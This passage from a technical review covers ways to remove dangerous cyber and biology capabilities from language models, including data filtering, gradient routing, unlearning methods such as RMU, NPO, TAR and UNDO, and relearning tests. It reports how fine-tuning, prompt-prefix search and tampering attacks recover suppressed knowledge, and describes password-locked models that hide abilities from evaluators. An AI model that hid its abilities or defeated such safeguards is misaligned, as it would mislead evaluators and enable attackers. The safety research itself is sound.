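Shilov and colleagues measured the effect with a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had in effect leaked into the remaining weights. With filtering, the model would have learned from all the unlabelled Spanish text.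 The leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, although even the largest is tiny by current standards.

In the Wikipedia experiment, the method did better than two document filters, one that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. After the deletion, the model was worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model. On the related subjects, it did better than the strictly filtered model but worse than the other one. Using the method was equivalent to wasting 5% or 6% of the computing power for training. All these results measure text prediction, because the models were too small to test for dangerous skills. Shilov and colleagues expect their method, like filtering, to be weak when a prompt contains the missing information.

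The earlier method did more damage to the model's general text prediction. Cloud and colleagues trained a 700-million-parameter model and used just 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to decide what to confine. Deleting the reserved part at first damaged the model's predictions of general web text even more than its predictions of text about dangerous biology, but a short period of further training on web text repaired most of the general damage. The team then retrained the model on two examples of the dangerous text. Its loss (a measure of prediction error) on that text was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 higher on general text. This suggests that the method singled out the subject, though the remaining effect was modest.

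*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several subjects, with a separate removable module for each dual-use ability, and tests the design on models with up to 5 billion parameters. The developer can switch on any combination of modules after a single training run. A vetted biologist could then use a version with the biology module while the public uses one without it.

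### Leaving tasks out of reinforcement learning

These experiments mostly targeted bodies of knowledge, such as biology and medicine, and it is unclear how well the methods would work on cyberattack skills. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for knowledge that is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. It seems to work less well for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text. Skill at cyberattacks probably falls in between, since much of it comes from ordinary programming. O'Brien and colleagues' filter would not have reduced this skill, because they used texts on offensive cybersecurity as examples of what the classifier should let through.

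Reinforcement learning may matter more than pretraining for practical skills. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. A developer who wants a model to be poor at cyberattacks can leave out the relevant tasks, such as breaking into a practice server or writing code that exploits a known flaw. This takes no extra computing power and doesn't require repeating pretraining. The model would probably also be worse at defensive work, because testing a company's security takes many of the same skills.

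How much leaving cyber tasks out of reinforcement learning reduces the ability depends on whether that training builds new skills or brings out existing ones. Rathi and Radford think later training mostly brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining. If they are right, leaving out the tasks suppresses the ability, and anyone with access to the weights could bring it out by training the model on such tasks. If reinforcement learning also builds new skills, such as carrying an intrusion through dozens of steps, leaving out the tasks could keep those skills from forming. A developer could test this by training two copies of the same pretrained model, one with the tasks and one without, and giving both the same cyber tests. If the copy trained without the tasks also improved a great deal, ordinary programming tasks would be teaching the skill.

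The developer must also decide which tasks count as dangerous. Finding a memory error in a program is routine maintenance, but it is also the first step in many attacks. Cloud and colleagues studied a simple version of this labelling problem by training an agent to move around a five-by-five grid with one good target and one bad one. The trainers could see which target the agent had reached in some rounds but not others.

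When the trainers could see only a few of the rounds and discarded the rest, the agent failed to learn the task, however long they trained it. Another agent, trained on a similarly reduced set of rounds from a version in which the trainers could see every outcome, did eventually learn, so a shortage of data was not the cause. When the trainers instead rewarded every round in which they did not see the agent reach the bad target, it learned to avoid that target only when they could check. Gradient routing sent what the agent learned about each target to a separate module. With labels for only 5% of cases, it did as well as the other methods did with six times as many labels.

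*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing to language models with up to 8 billion parameters during reinforcement learning. The pretrained model stays fixed, and the new learning goes into small add-on components. Both works deal with unwanted behaviour, but a developer could in principle confine practice at cyberattacks to a removable component in the same way. Deleting the component would not affect what the model learned in pretraining.

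### What happens when a defeater appears late

None of these methods can be applied to a finished model. Filtering changes the data a model learns from, so the developer has to start pretraining again to benefit from a new filter. For *Deep Ignorance*, one training run took about five days on 128 high-end chips, and all the pretraining runs together cost $476,000. Those models were small and weaker than other open models of similar size. A frontier model costs far more, and the developer would also have to repeat the later stages of training.

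If the defeater appears before reinforcement learning, the developer can still easily leave out tasks. If it appears soon afterwards, the developer can return to a saved copy of the pretrained model and repeat only the later stages. As another compromise, the developer can go back to the last phase of pretraining, which for the models in *Deep Ignorance* would mean repeating 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens. It is hard to know how much that would help, because all four filtered models were also trained on filtered data in the main phase.

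Retraining after release produces a new model but leaves the old one in use. The developer would have to restrict or withdraw the old version while training the new one, which makes defeater D2.2, the worry about incentives against a shutdown, more pressing. If the weights are public, people can keep using the old version indefinitely. These problems give the developer a strong reason to try erasing the skill from the finished model first, even if the result is less durable.

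The developer can avoid some of this by planning ahead. With selective gradient masking, a single training run produces both a full version of the model and a version without the dangerous subject, so if a defeater appears later, the developer might only need to deploy the second version. Rathi and Radford suggest training on filtered data by default and teaching the subject to a separate version for trusted users, which they expect to be reasonably cheap for the developer.

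Both plans require the developer to choose which subject to target before training begins. This is feasible for virology. For novel cyberattacks, the developer would have to target the broader skills that such attacks probably require, and the model would lose more of its useful abilities as a result.

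## How can a capability be taken out of a model that is already trained?

Unlearning is further training meant to erase chosen knowledge or skills from a trained model. The quickest methods need only a few hundred training updates, so a developer who has confirmed a defeater could test a modified model long before a replacement finished pretraining on filtered data.

Researchers first worked on unlearning for privacy. The aim there is to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain records, such as one person's data (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024, *Negative Preference Optimization*). A dangerous skill is harder to specify, because no list of documents contains exactly that skill.

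### A set to forget, a set to retain and a loss

Most methods start with two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of what the developer wants to erase, and the retain set contains examples of what the model should keep. The third ingredient is a loss, the number that training tries to make smaller. A simple one is:

$$\mathcal{L} = -L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}}$$

Each term on the right is the model's average error in predicting the text in that set. Because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse at predicting the forget set while keeping it good at predicting the retain set.

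A mistake in either set can spoil the result. After releasing *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) found that their retain set contained much of the material the model was meant to forget. Training had both erased and restored the same knowledge, which left the models with a weakness that people could exploit with prompts. The weakness disappeared when the team cleaned the data and trained new models.

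Another problem is that the first term of the loss has no lower limit, because a model's predictions can always get worse. When Zhang and colleagues trained on this term alone, a method called gradient ascent, the model soon produced gibberish on every subject.

### Representation misdirection

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced both a test of dangerous knowledge and a method for lowering scores on it, called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). RMU works on the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next as the model reads. When the text is about the dangerous subject, RMU disrupts the activations at one fairly early layer, which leaves the later layers with little they can use. The forget loss is:

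$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The retain loss has the same form but a different target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

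Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$. The symbols have these meanings:

- $D_{\text{forget}}$ and $D_{\text{retain}}$ are the two sets of text. A passage from one of them is $x_f$ or $x_r$, its length in tokens is $L_f$ or $L_r$, and $t$ is a single token.
- $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the list of activations at the chosen layer for token $t$ in the model under training. $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ is the same list in an untouched copy of the original model.
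- $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction, a vector of length 1 that the developer draws once and then keeps fixed.
- $c$ sets the size of the target vector, and $\alpha$ sets how much the retain loss counts.
- The double bars with the small 2s give the squared distance between two vectors, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over passages.

In one update, the algorithm runs a passage about hacking and a passage from Wikipedia through the model. The forget loss pulls the activations for every token in the hacking passage towards the same large vector, $c\,\mathbf{u}$. Activations normally differ from token to token, and the later layers use those differences to interpret the text. The differences shrink as the activations converge.

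The retain loss penalises any change from the original activations on the Wikipedia passage. It is zero at the first update, when the two models are identical, and takes effect once the weights have changed. The algorithm then adjusts only the weights in the chosen layer and the two layers before it.

Li and colleagues tried 150, 300 and 500 updates. In Yi-34B, the activations on dangerous text grew sharply after about 200 updates, while those on harmless biology and computing text stayed close to their original size. An earlier version of RMU had pushed the activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's, but the team later found that the direction made no difference and that the increase in size explained the effect. This suggests that RMU disrupts the model's processing of a subject more than it erases what the model knows, which is consistent with the title of a LessWrong forum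 post, *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*.

For the cyber forget set, Li and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub with keywords such as "firmware extraction" and "network sniffing". They kept passages that another language model rated at least 9 out of 10 for detail about offensive hacking. The table shows the percentage of questions that three open models from 2023 answered correctly before and after RMU. Guessing would score 25%.

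| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | General knowledge (MMLU) | Virology (part of MMLU) | Computer security (part of MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

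These results were impressive at the time. Three older methods the team tried on Zephyr-7B lowered its scores on dangerous knowledge less and damaged its general knowledge far more. RMU also left Zephyr's score on dangerous chemistry, which it did not target, unchanged at 45.8%.

The last two columns show the collateral loss. General knowledge scores fell by one or two points, but computer security scores fell by 20 to 38, even though the MMLU questions on that subject are introductory. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the retain set. It consisted of general Wikipedia text, so training included nothing to preserve elementary security knowledge as it removed offensive skills. They had also collected a retain set on computing, but RMU worked better when the retain set had little in common with the forget set.

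Average scores can hide another drawback. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that a single word from the forget set in an otherwise harmless question can make a model treated this way malfunction. The paper compares such words to backdoor triggers, which are inputs that activate a hidden flaw. This could make the model useless to a security team whose messages often mention exploits.

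Li and colleagues also tried to get the knowledge back with an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a prompt. The attack got an answer from the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but the treated model still produced gibberish after 2,500. They tested only one prompt for each subject. Fine-tuning on the cyber forget set did restore the WMDP-Cyber score, and the team recommended RMU mainly for models that stay on the developer's servers.

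### What WMDP-Cyber measures

WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, 1,987 of them about cybersecurity. Many of these ask about a piece of code or a captured network message. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, the writers asked about knowledge that leads to, is related to, or is part of the knowledge they were worried about.

In the standard WMDP-Cyber test, the tester compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D and takes the most probable letter as its answer, so the model never has to write anything. The test doesn't measure whether the model can explore an unfamiliar system, run tools, read error messages or change its plan when something fails, all of which it would have to do to carry out an attack. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a high score may lack the reasoning needed to use its knowledge.

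They are more confident about low scores, arguing that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. That argument is reasonable for an ordinary model but weaker for one just trained to fail on this subject. RMU could prevent the model from answering questions that look like the forget set while leaving its programming skill intact, and a model that programs well can work out a lot from documentation. In a safety case, this possibility would be an undercutting defeater for the argument from low scores.

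The 25% baseline is also slightly misleading. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a check of 128 questions from WMDP-Cyber, in which people judged 20 to be harmless. One asks which command changes the permissions of a file. Suppose a model starts at 58% and unlearning reduces it to guessing on the dangerous questions only. Its score would then be:

$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 0.30$$

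So a score of 25% may mean that unlearning has also erased ordinary computing knowledge. On WMDP-Bio, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a model that knew no biology could still beat the 31% that Zephyr scored after RMU. This is another hint that RMU interferes with how the model reads the questions and does not only remove knowledge.

Hands-on exercises come closer to measuring the ability that matters. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) examines 1,435 attempts by six frontier models at 240 such challenges. Its main criticism is that the usual scoring checks only whether the model found the text, so a model that remembered a published solution would get the same credit as one that found and used the system's flaw.

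No one appears to have published a test of an unlearned model on exercises like these, or on any long task where the model acts by itself. This is a serious gap for a developer who wants to answer D1, the doubt about late detection, by making the model worse at novel attacks. Most of the published evidence for unlearning is changes in scores on multiple-choice questions, which are unlike the tasks an attacker would give the model.

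### Preference-style losses and rerouting

Zhang and colleagues traced the collapse under gradient ascent to the fact that it never eases off. Even when a model has stopped predicting a forget-set passage, each update pushes just as hard as before, and the damage spreads. Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), adapts a standard method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. NPO uses only the worse answers, which here are the forget set:

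$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the unwanted text $y$ after the prompt $x$ under the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under the original model. The developer chooses the positive number $\beta$.

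Write $r$ for the ratio of the two probabilities. Differentiating the loss shows that NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies the push from each example by:

$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

At the start, $r$ is 1, so $w$ is 1 and NPO is the same as gradient ascent. With $\beta$ set to 1, once the model has become a hundred times less likely to produce the text, $w$ is about 0.02 and NPO barely lowers the probability any further. If $\beta$ is close to zero, $w$ stays near 1 and NPO remains nearly the same as gradient ascent.

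Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on biographies of 200 fictitious authors. Combined with a retain loss, it could make a model forget half of the authors and still work reasonably well, whereas earlier methods had struggled with a tenth. It takes as much compute as an ordinary fine-tuning run, plus what is needed to calculate the original model's probabilities for comparison. But these results are only weak evidence about removing hacking skills, because offensive security overlaps with most of programming, while an invented biography has little connection to the rest of what the model has learned.

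Representation rerouting, the technique behind the circuit breaking that O'Brien and colleagues tried, changes a model's activations on harmful text, as RMU does. RMU pushes those activations toward a random target, while rerouting only requires them to become orthogonal (at right angles) to the original model's activations. Rerouting probably takes about as much compute as RMU, because both fine-tune a model by comparing its activations with a target.

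Tamirisa and colleagues used a version of Llama-3-8B with rerouting as a baseline for refusing harmful requests. It scored 8.0 on a conversation test, compared with 8.1 for the original model, so the collateral loss was small by that measure. The test does not measure whether the model became worse at other tasks, such as finding bugs.

### Training against simulated attackers

The method that Tamirisa and colleagues developed, tampering attack resistance (TAR), assumes that an attacker will fine-tune the model and prepares it for this in advance. They first apply an ordinary unlearning method, which gives each token of dangerous text its own random target for the activations. The second stage repeats the following steps 750 times:

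1. The algorithm copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on dangerous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At several points along the way, it measures how uncertain the copy still is about text on the subject.
3. It adjusts the original model so that the next attack would leave its copy more uncertain.
4. In the same adjustment, a retain loss keeps the model close to its previous behaviour on harmless text.

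When the team rewarded the model in step 2 for high prediction error after the attack, it learned to disrupt only the attacker's first few steps. Rewarding it for uncertainty instead disrupted the whole attack.

TAR takes far more computation than RMU. The simulated attacks alone come to 48,000 training steps, about a hundred times as many as the longest RMU run, and Tamirisa and colleagues used eight high-end A100 chips for a model with only 8 billion parameters. The collateral loss is also larger. On the same Llama model, the two methods compare as follows for cybersecurity:

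| Llama-3-8B | WMDP-Cyber | General knowledge (MMLU without computer security) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.4 | 68.2 |
| After RMU | 29.5 | 66.8 |
| After TAR | 23.6 | 60.7 |

After a range of fine-tuning attacks, the average WMDP-Cyber score was 28.6% with TAR and 42.2% with RMU. But TAR also lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points across three separate models, one each for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Restricting all three subjects in one model might lower them further.

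The developer can give up some general knowledge for more resistance to attacks by increasing the weight on the simulated attacks. In the biology experiment, a weight of 1 reduced general knowledge from 67.3% to 62.5%, and the average score after attacks was 39.9%. With a weight of 4, general knowledge fell to 54.7% and the average score after attacks was 35.2%.

TAR can also inconvenience honest customers. If their fine-tuning data happens to include material from the forget set, the model could end up performing badly at everything. They could still fine-tune the biology model on economics, which raised its economics score by five points.

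### Distilling an unlearned model

All these methods modify the existing weights, which may still hold the unwanted ability after the model has stopped showing it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the model, after unlearning, as a "teacher" for a new "student" model that starts with random weights. In this process, called distillation, the student learns to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token. If the teacher never displays the unwanted ability, the student should have little opportunity to acquire it.

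Lee and colleagues tested the reasoning with small models of 100 million parameters that had learned both English and Korean. They trained one of these to imitate a model that had seen only English, until the two gave almost identical outputs. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the imitator learned it much faster. A model trained from random weights to imitate the same English model did not have this advantage. So even a perfect match in outputs would not show that a model had lost an ability.

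In further experiments, the teacher was a model that had undergone ordinary unlearning, and its students resisted relearning much better than it did. The quality of the teacher affected the quality of the student. In an arithmetic test meant to remove multiplication and division, the unlearning method RMU damaged addition and subtraction more than another method did, and its student was also worse.

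Training a fresh student costs about as much as pretraining. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), that resets the model only partly:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ stands for the weights after ordinary unlearning, and $N$ is random noise like that used to initialize a new model. The symbols $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have new meanings here. The first, between 0 and 1, sets how far to reset the model, and the second sets the strength of the noise. With $\alpha$ at 0.6 and $\beta$ at 0.1, for example, the developer shrinks every weight to 40% of its value and adds a little noise. The developer then repairs the damaged model by distilling the teacher into it.

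A larger $\alpha$ makes relearning harder and the repair longer. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing power that retraining took. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering requires sorting all of it.

Those figures come from the small language and arithmetic models, and English is much easier to separate from Korean than network defence is from network attack. Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about 2 billion parameters, using WMDP. It slowed relearning in every configuration but lowered general knowledge by 4.88%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. They suspect that they repaired the model too briefly, with text amounting to 0.015% of its original training data. A full repair might recover the loss, but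 nobody has shown this in a large model.

UNDO is more economical if the developer already plans to distil the model. Many companies distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and unlearning beforehand would add little to the cost. For a flagship model that the company serves at full size, UNDO would still cost a large fraction of a new pretraining run.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

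Much of the recent work tries to reduce the damage RMU does to a model's other capabilities. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing activations without regard to which features they carry, and disturbs selected features instead. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses null-space projection, which confines changes to directions that should hardly affect what the model needs to keep. With this method, Llama-3-8B and Yi-34B scored lower on WMDP-Bio and WMDP-Cyber than they did with RMU, and slightly higher on general knowledge, though still below the original models.

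*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) uses a model's unsupported or unstable answers to find where to intervene. It reports WMDP scores near chance, with less damage to general knowledge than aggressive methods such as gradient ascent cause.

It is hard to say which unlearning method works best, because the papers use different models and settings, and RMU had already brought WMDP scores close to chance in 2024. Lowering them by another point or two would be weak evidence about whether a current frontier model could still break into a network. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* reviewed the field in 2026 and still listed recoverable knowledge and nonsensical output among the known problems.

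*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports one of the best published scores, using a method that alters the model's activations while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. On Zephyr-7B, this lowered the WMDP-Cyber score from 43.1% to 26.5% and general knowledge from 58.9% to 58.1%. Both results are slightly better than RMU's. But the ability remains in the weights, so the redirection is a safeguard and cannot support an inability argument.

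### Choosing a method

Because the old model stays in use until a replacement is ready, a developer may want to combine a fast method with a durable one. It could apply RMU within days of confirming a defeater, restrict access to the resulting model, and distil a more durable version over the following months. It would have to test both versions, and the RMU version would support at most a temporary safety case.

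The speeds below are rough estimates based on the amount of training each method requires.

| Method | Cost | Speed | What the developer must possess |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 150 to 500 updates to three layers | Hours | The weights, text on the dangerous subject and general text |
| NPO | A fine-tuning run, with ten passes over the forget set in one test | Hours | The weights, a forget set, the original model's probabilities and usually a retain set |
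| Representation rerouting | A fine-tuning run, probably similar to RMU | Hours | The weights, harmful examples and harmless examples |
| TAR | 750 updates, each with a simulated attack of 64 steps | Days for a small model, longer for a large one | The weights, very clean forget and retain sets, and a good idea of how attackers will fine-tune |
| Distillation into a fresh model | About as much as pretraining | Weeks or months for a frontier model | An unlearned teacher and a very large body of unlabelled text |
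| UNDO | 60% to 80% of retraining at its strongest setting, less at weaker ones | Somewhat faster than a fresh model | The same as for a fresh model, plus the teacher's weights |
| Redirection while the model runs | A search for the best settings, with no training | Hours | Control of the software that runs the model, and examples of both kinds of text |

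## How can evaluators tell removal from suppression?

Removal and suppression can produce the same low score on a test. To find out which has happened, evaluators try to bring the ability back.

### The relearning test

In a relearning test, an evaluator fine-tunes the modified model on material about the targeted subject and measures how quickly the ability returns. Suppose a model scores 70% on a test of cyber knowledge, 28% after unlearning, and 62% after some fine-tuning. It has regained 34 of the 42 points it lost, or 81%.

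Either the unlearned model kept the knowledge all along or the fine-tuning taught it again. To find out which, the evaluator gives the same fine-tuning to a control, a model that never learned the subject. Suppose the control reaches 40%. The unlearned model's score of 62% would then suggest that much of the knowledge was still in its weights, whereas a score of 41% would fit removal. If the control had reached 60%, the test could hardly distinguish the two explanations, because the fine-tuning alone would have taught so much.

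The ideal control is a model with the same design and training data as the original, except that the data leaves out material on the subject. This requires a second pretraining run, which few people can afford for a large model. Evaluators can instead design the fine-tuning so that it could not have taught the model the answers.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, take this second route, starting from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the true date were 1949, the model would have read a different date in training and its weights would be slightly different. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the weights afterwards would not differ predictably between the two cases:

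$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

Here $Y$ is the correct answer, $\theta$ is the weights after the original training and $U$ is the unlearning process. Mutual information, $I$, measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They split a set of facts into two groups, unlearn both, retrain the model on the first group and test it on the second. They choose facts that reveal almost nothing about each other, such as the years of unconnected historical events. If the model can again answer questions about the second group, the retraining can't have taught it those answers.

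### How much came back after unlearning

Deeb and Roger tried this on Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods, including RMU. They measured the result as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{score of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{score of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning had done little damage to the rest of the model. Stronger unlearning did not help much. Most of the historical dates still came back even when RMU was set so high that accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25%.

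The 88% is not comparable with the 81% in the invented example, because a recovery rate is above zero even when a model has recovered nothing. If the original model in that example scored 72% after the same fine-tuning, the recovery rate would be 86% for the unlearned model and 56% for the control, which never had the knowledge. Random guessing on four-choice questions would give a rate of about 35%.

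Unlearning seemed to work on only one set of facts. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years and taught the model these facts by fine-tuning. A model that had never seen these people scored at most 31.2% after retraining, which confirmed that the facts were independent. Two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35%, so they may have removed nearly everything, but the rate for the third, RMU, was still high. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is superficial and easier to erase, so a developer who tests unlearning on such knowledge may get too favourable a result.

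In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared RMU and NPO with ordinary refusal training on Zephyr-7B, which originally scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio, the test of dangerous biology. They then fine-tuned the models on text that excluded the dangerous subject. The last two columns show two other ways of recovering the knowledge, neither of which changes the weights.

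| Treatment | WMDP-Bio after treatment | After fine-tuning on ten harmless examples | After editing the model's activations | With an optimised prompt prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 61.6 | 64.7 | 53.9 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.7 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Refusal training | 27.9 | 57.0 | 50.7 | 49.0 |

Fine-tuning recovered about 92% of the points lost to RMU, 80% of those lost to refusal training, and 66% of those lost to NPO. By this measure, the knowledge was easier to recover after RMU than after refusal training, even though refusal training isn't meant to remove knowledge. NPO resisted recovery best but lowered general knowledge by six points, compared with one point for RMU.

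Ten examples that leave out the dangerous material could not have taught a model this much, so the recovery is good evidence of suppression even without a control. Łucki and colleagues call the examples unrelated, which slightly overstates it, because they came from a retain set meant to cover neighbouring subjects such as general biology. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), which tests related methods, reports that truly irrelevant examples did not restore the knowledge. It also reports that fine-tuning on biology restored cyber knowledge and vice versa, which should not have happened if RMU had erased both.

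Łucki and colleagues adapted the automated prompt search that Li and colleagues had tried to the way RMU works, and found prefixes that raised scores across the whole test. The original search had failed against RMU, so this result overturns an earlier reassurance. However, the model was often wrong and overconfident when it then answered in its own words, so a multiple-choice score can recover further than the ability to help anyone.

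Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight unlearning methods to make 65 models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then tried to recover dangerous biology knowledge with eleven attacks. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and the other six, called "tampering" attacks, changed the weights or activations. The table shows results for the original model and three of the unlearning methods.

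| Model | WMDP-Bio | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting kept the model fluent, and the best prompt recovered only two of the 44 points the method had removed, but tampering recovered 40. Every method that left the model useful lost more than 30 points of its effect within 16 fine-tuning steps, and for six of the eight methods a single step restored over 25 points. So little training is unlikely to have taught a model that much biology from scratch.

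### Filtered and distilled models

Lee and colleagues used a true control for the comparison, because their language and arithmetic models were small enough to pretrain a second time without the unwanted subject. They fine-tuned each model on that subject for 500 steps at several learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and recorded the fastest recovery.

The unlearned models recovered the capability quickly, but in some cases the fresh students distilled from them were nearly as slow as the filtered control. Those students had to learn the subject almost as if for the first time, which is close to the definition of removal.

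The filtered control also learned the subject, but more slowly. No method stops a determined person from teaching a model something new. Filtering or distillation can at most make the attacker do the training needed to teach it. O'Brien and colleagues found similar relearning results for filtering, in larger models and on a more realistic subject. The evidence that filtering and distillation come closer to removal than unlearning does therefore seems fairly good for knowledge, but there is no comparable experiment for hacking skill.

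### False signs of removal

A relearning test may recover nothing because the test was poor. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that some unlearning methods slowed relearning of WMDP-Bio, but only at low learning rates. No method tested prevented relearning once the testers had tried enough rates. However, part of the recovery could be new learning, because the testers fine-tuned on some of WMDP-Bio and tested on the rest, and some WMDP questions draw on the same information. Deeb and Roger had avoided the original WMDP because of this overlap.

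Test results also depend on the training algorithm used to try to recover the forgotten content. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) includes a control trained only on the material to be kept. With one common algorithm, no forgotten content came back in any model, so every unlearning method looked as good as the control. With another, all the models broke down. The training text also affected the results. Models that seemed robust when the attacker had only harmless text could reproduce most of the forgotten content when the attacker also had some of the original material.

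Evaluators can also mistake suppression for removal if they stop fine-tuning too early. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) illustrates this, though it deals with a behaviour rather than knowledge. One hardened model showed the unwanted behaviour about 3% of the time after fine-tuning on ten examples, but 88% of the time after twenty-five.

Some models resist relearning because they no longer work. In the table from Che and colleagues, tampering restored only eight points to the TAR model, but its conversation score had already fallen from 7.8 to 1.2. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. RMU models, which still worked, regained an average of 27 points across biology and cyber questions. Models that had changed a great deal on ordinary text regained little because their general behaviour had collapsed.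 Evaluators should therefore test general ability alongside relearning.

Comparing the number of points regained can also mislead when the starting scores differ. A model that goes from 45% to 62% regains fewer points than one that goes from 28% to 62%, but an attacker ends up with the same knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing versions with nearly identical scores after unlearning. Its new method still performed better, with less knowledge returning on questions the attacker had not trained on, although some did return.

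A control model that never learned the subject can't reveal that a fine-tuning test is too weak, because it would show no ability under a weak test either. The evaluator also needs a second control, in which the ability is known to be present but hidden. If fine-tuning can't bring out the ability in that model, failing to bring it out in the unlearned model is very little evidence that the ability was removed.

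### Models with a known hidden ability

Researchers can build a model with a known but hidden ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Anyone with the password can confirm that the ability is there. The researchers then tried to recover it without the password. This tests elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools or fine-tuning.

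Fine-tuning on good worked examples was very effective at recovering hidden performance. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one example was often enough to recover most of it, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one area of mathematics also recovered performance in the others, and training on one subject could recover performance in another, even if it was locked with a different password. Training on a subject that wasn't locked worked poorly.

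The results were worse when the examples came from a weaker model. Performance rose above that model's level but often stayed well below what the password unlocked. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score answers, recovered most of the coding ability but much less of the mathematical ability, because the locked model imitated such a weak mathematician that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

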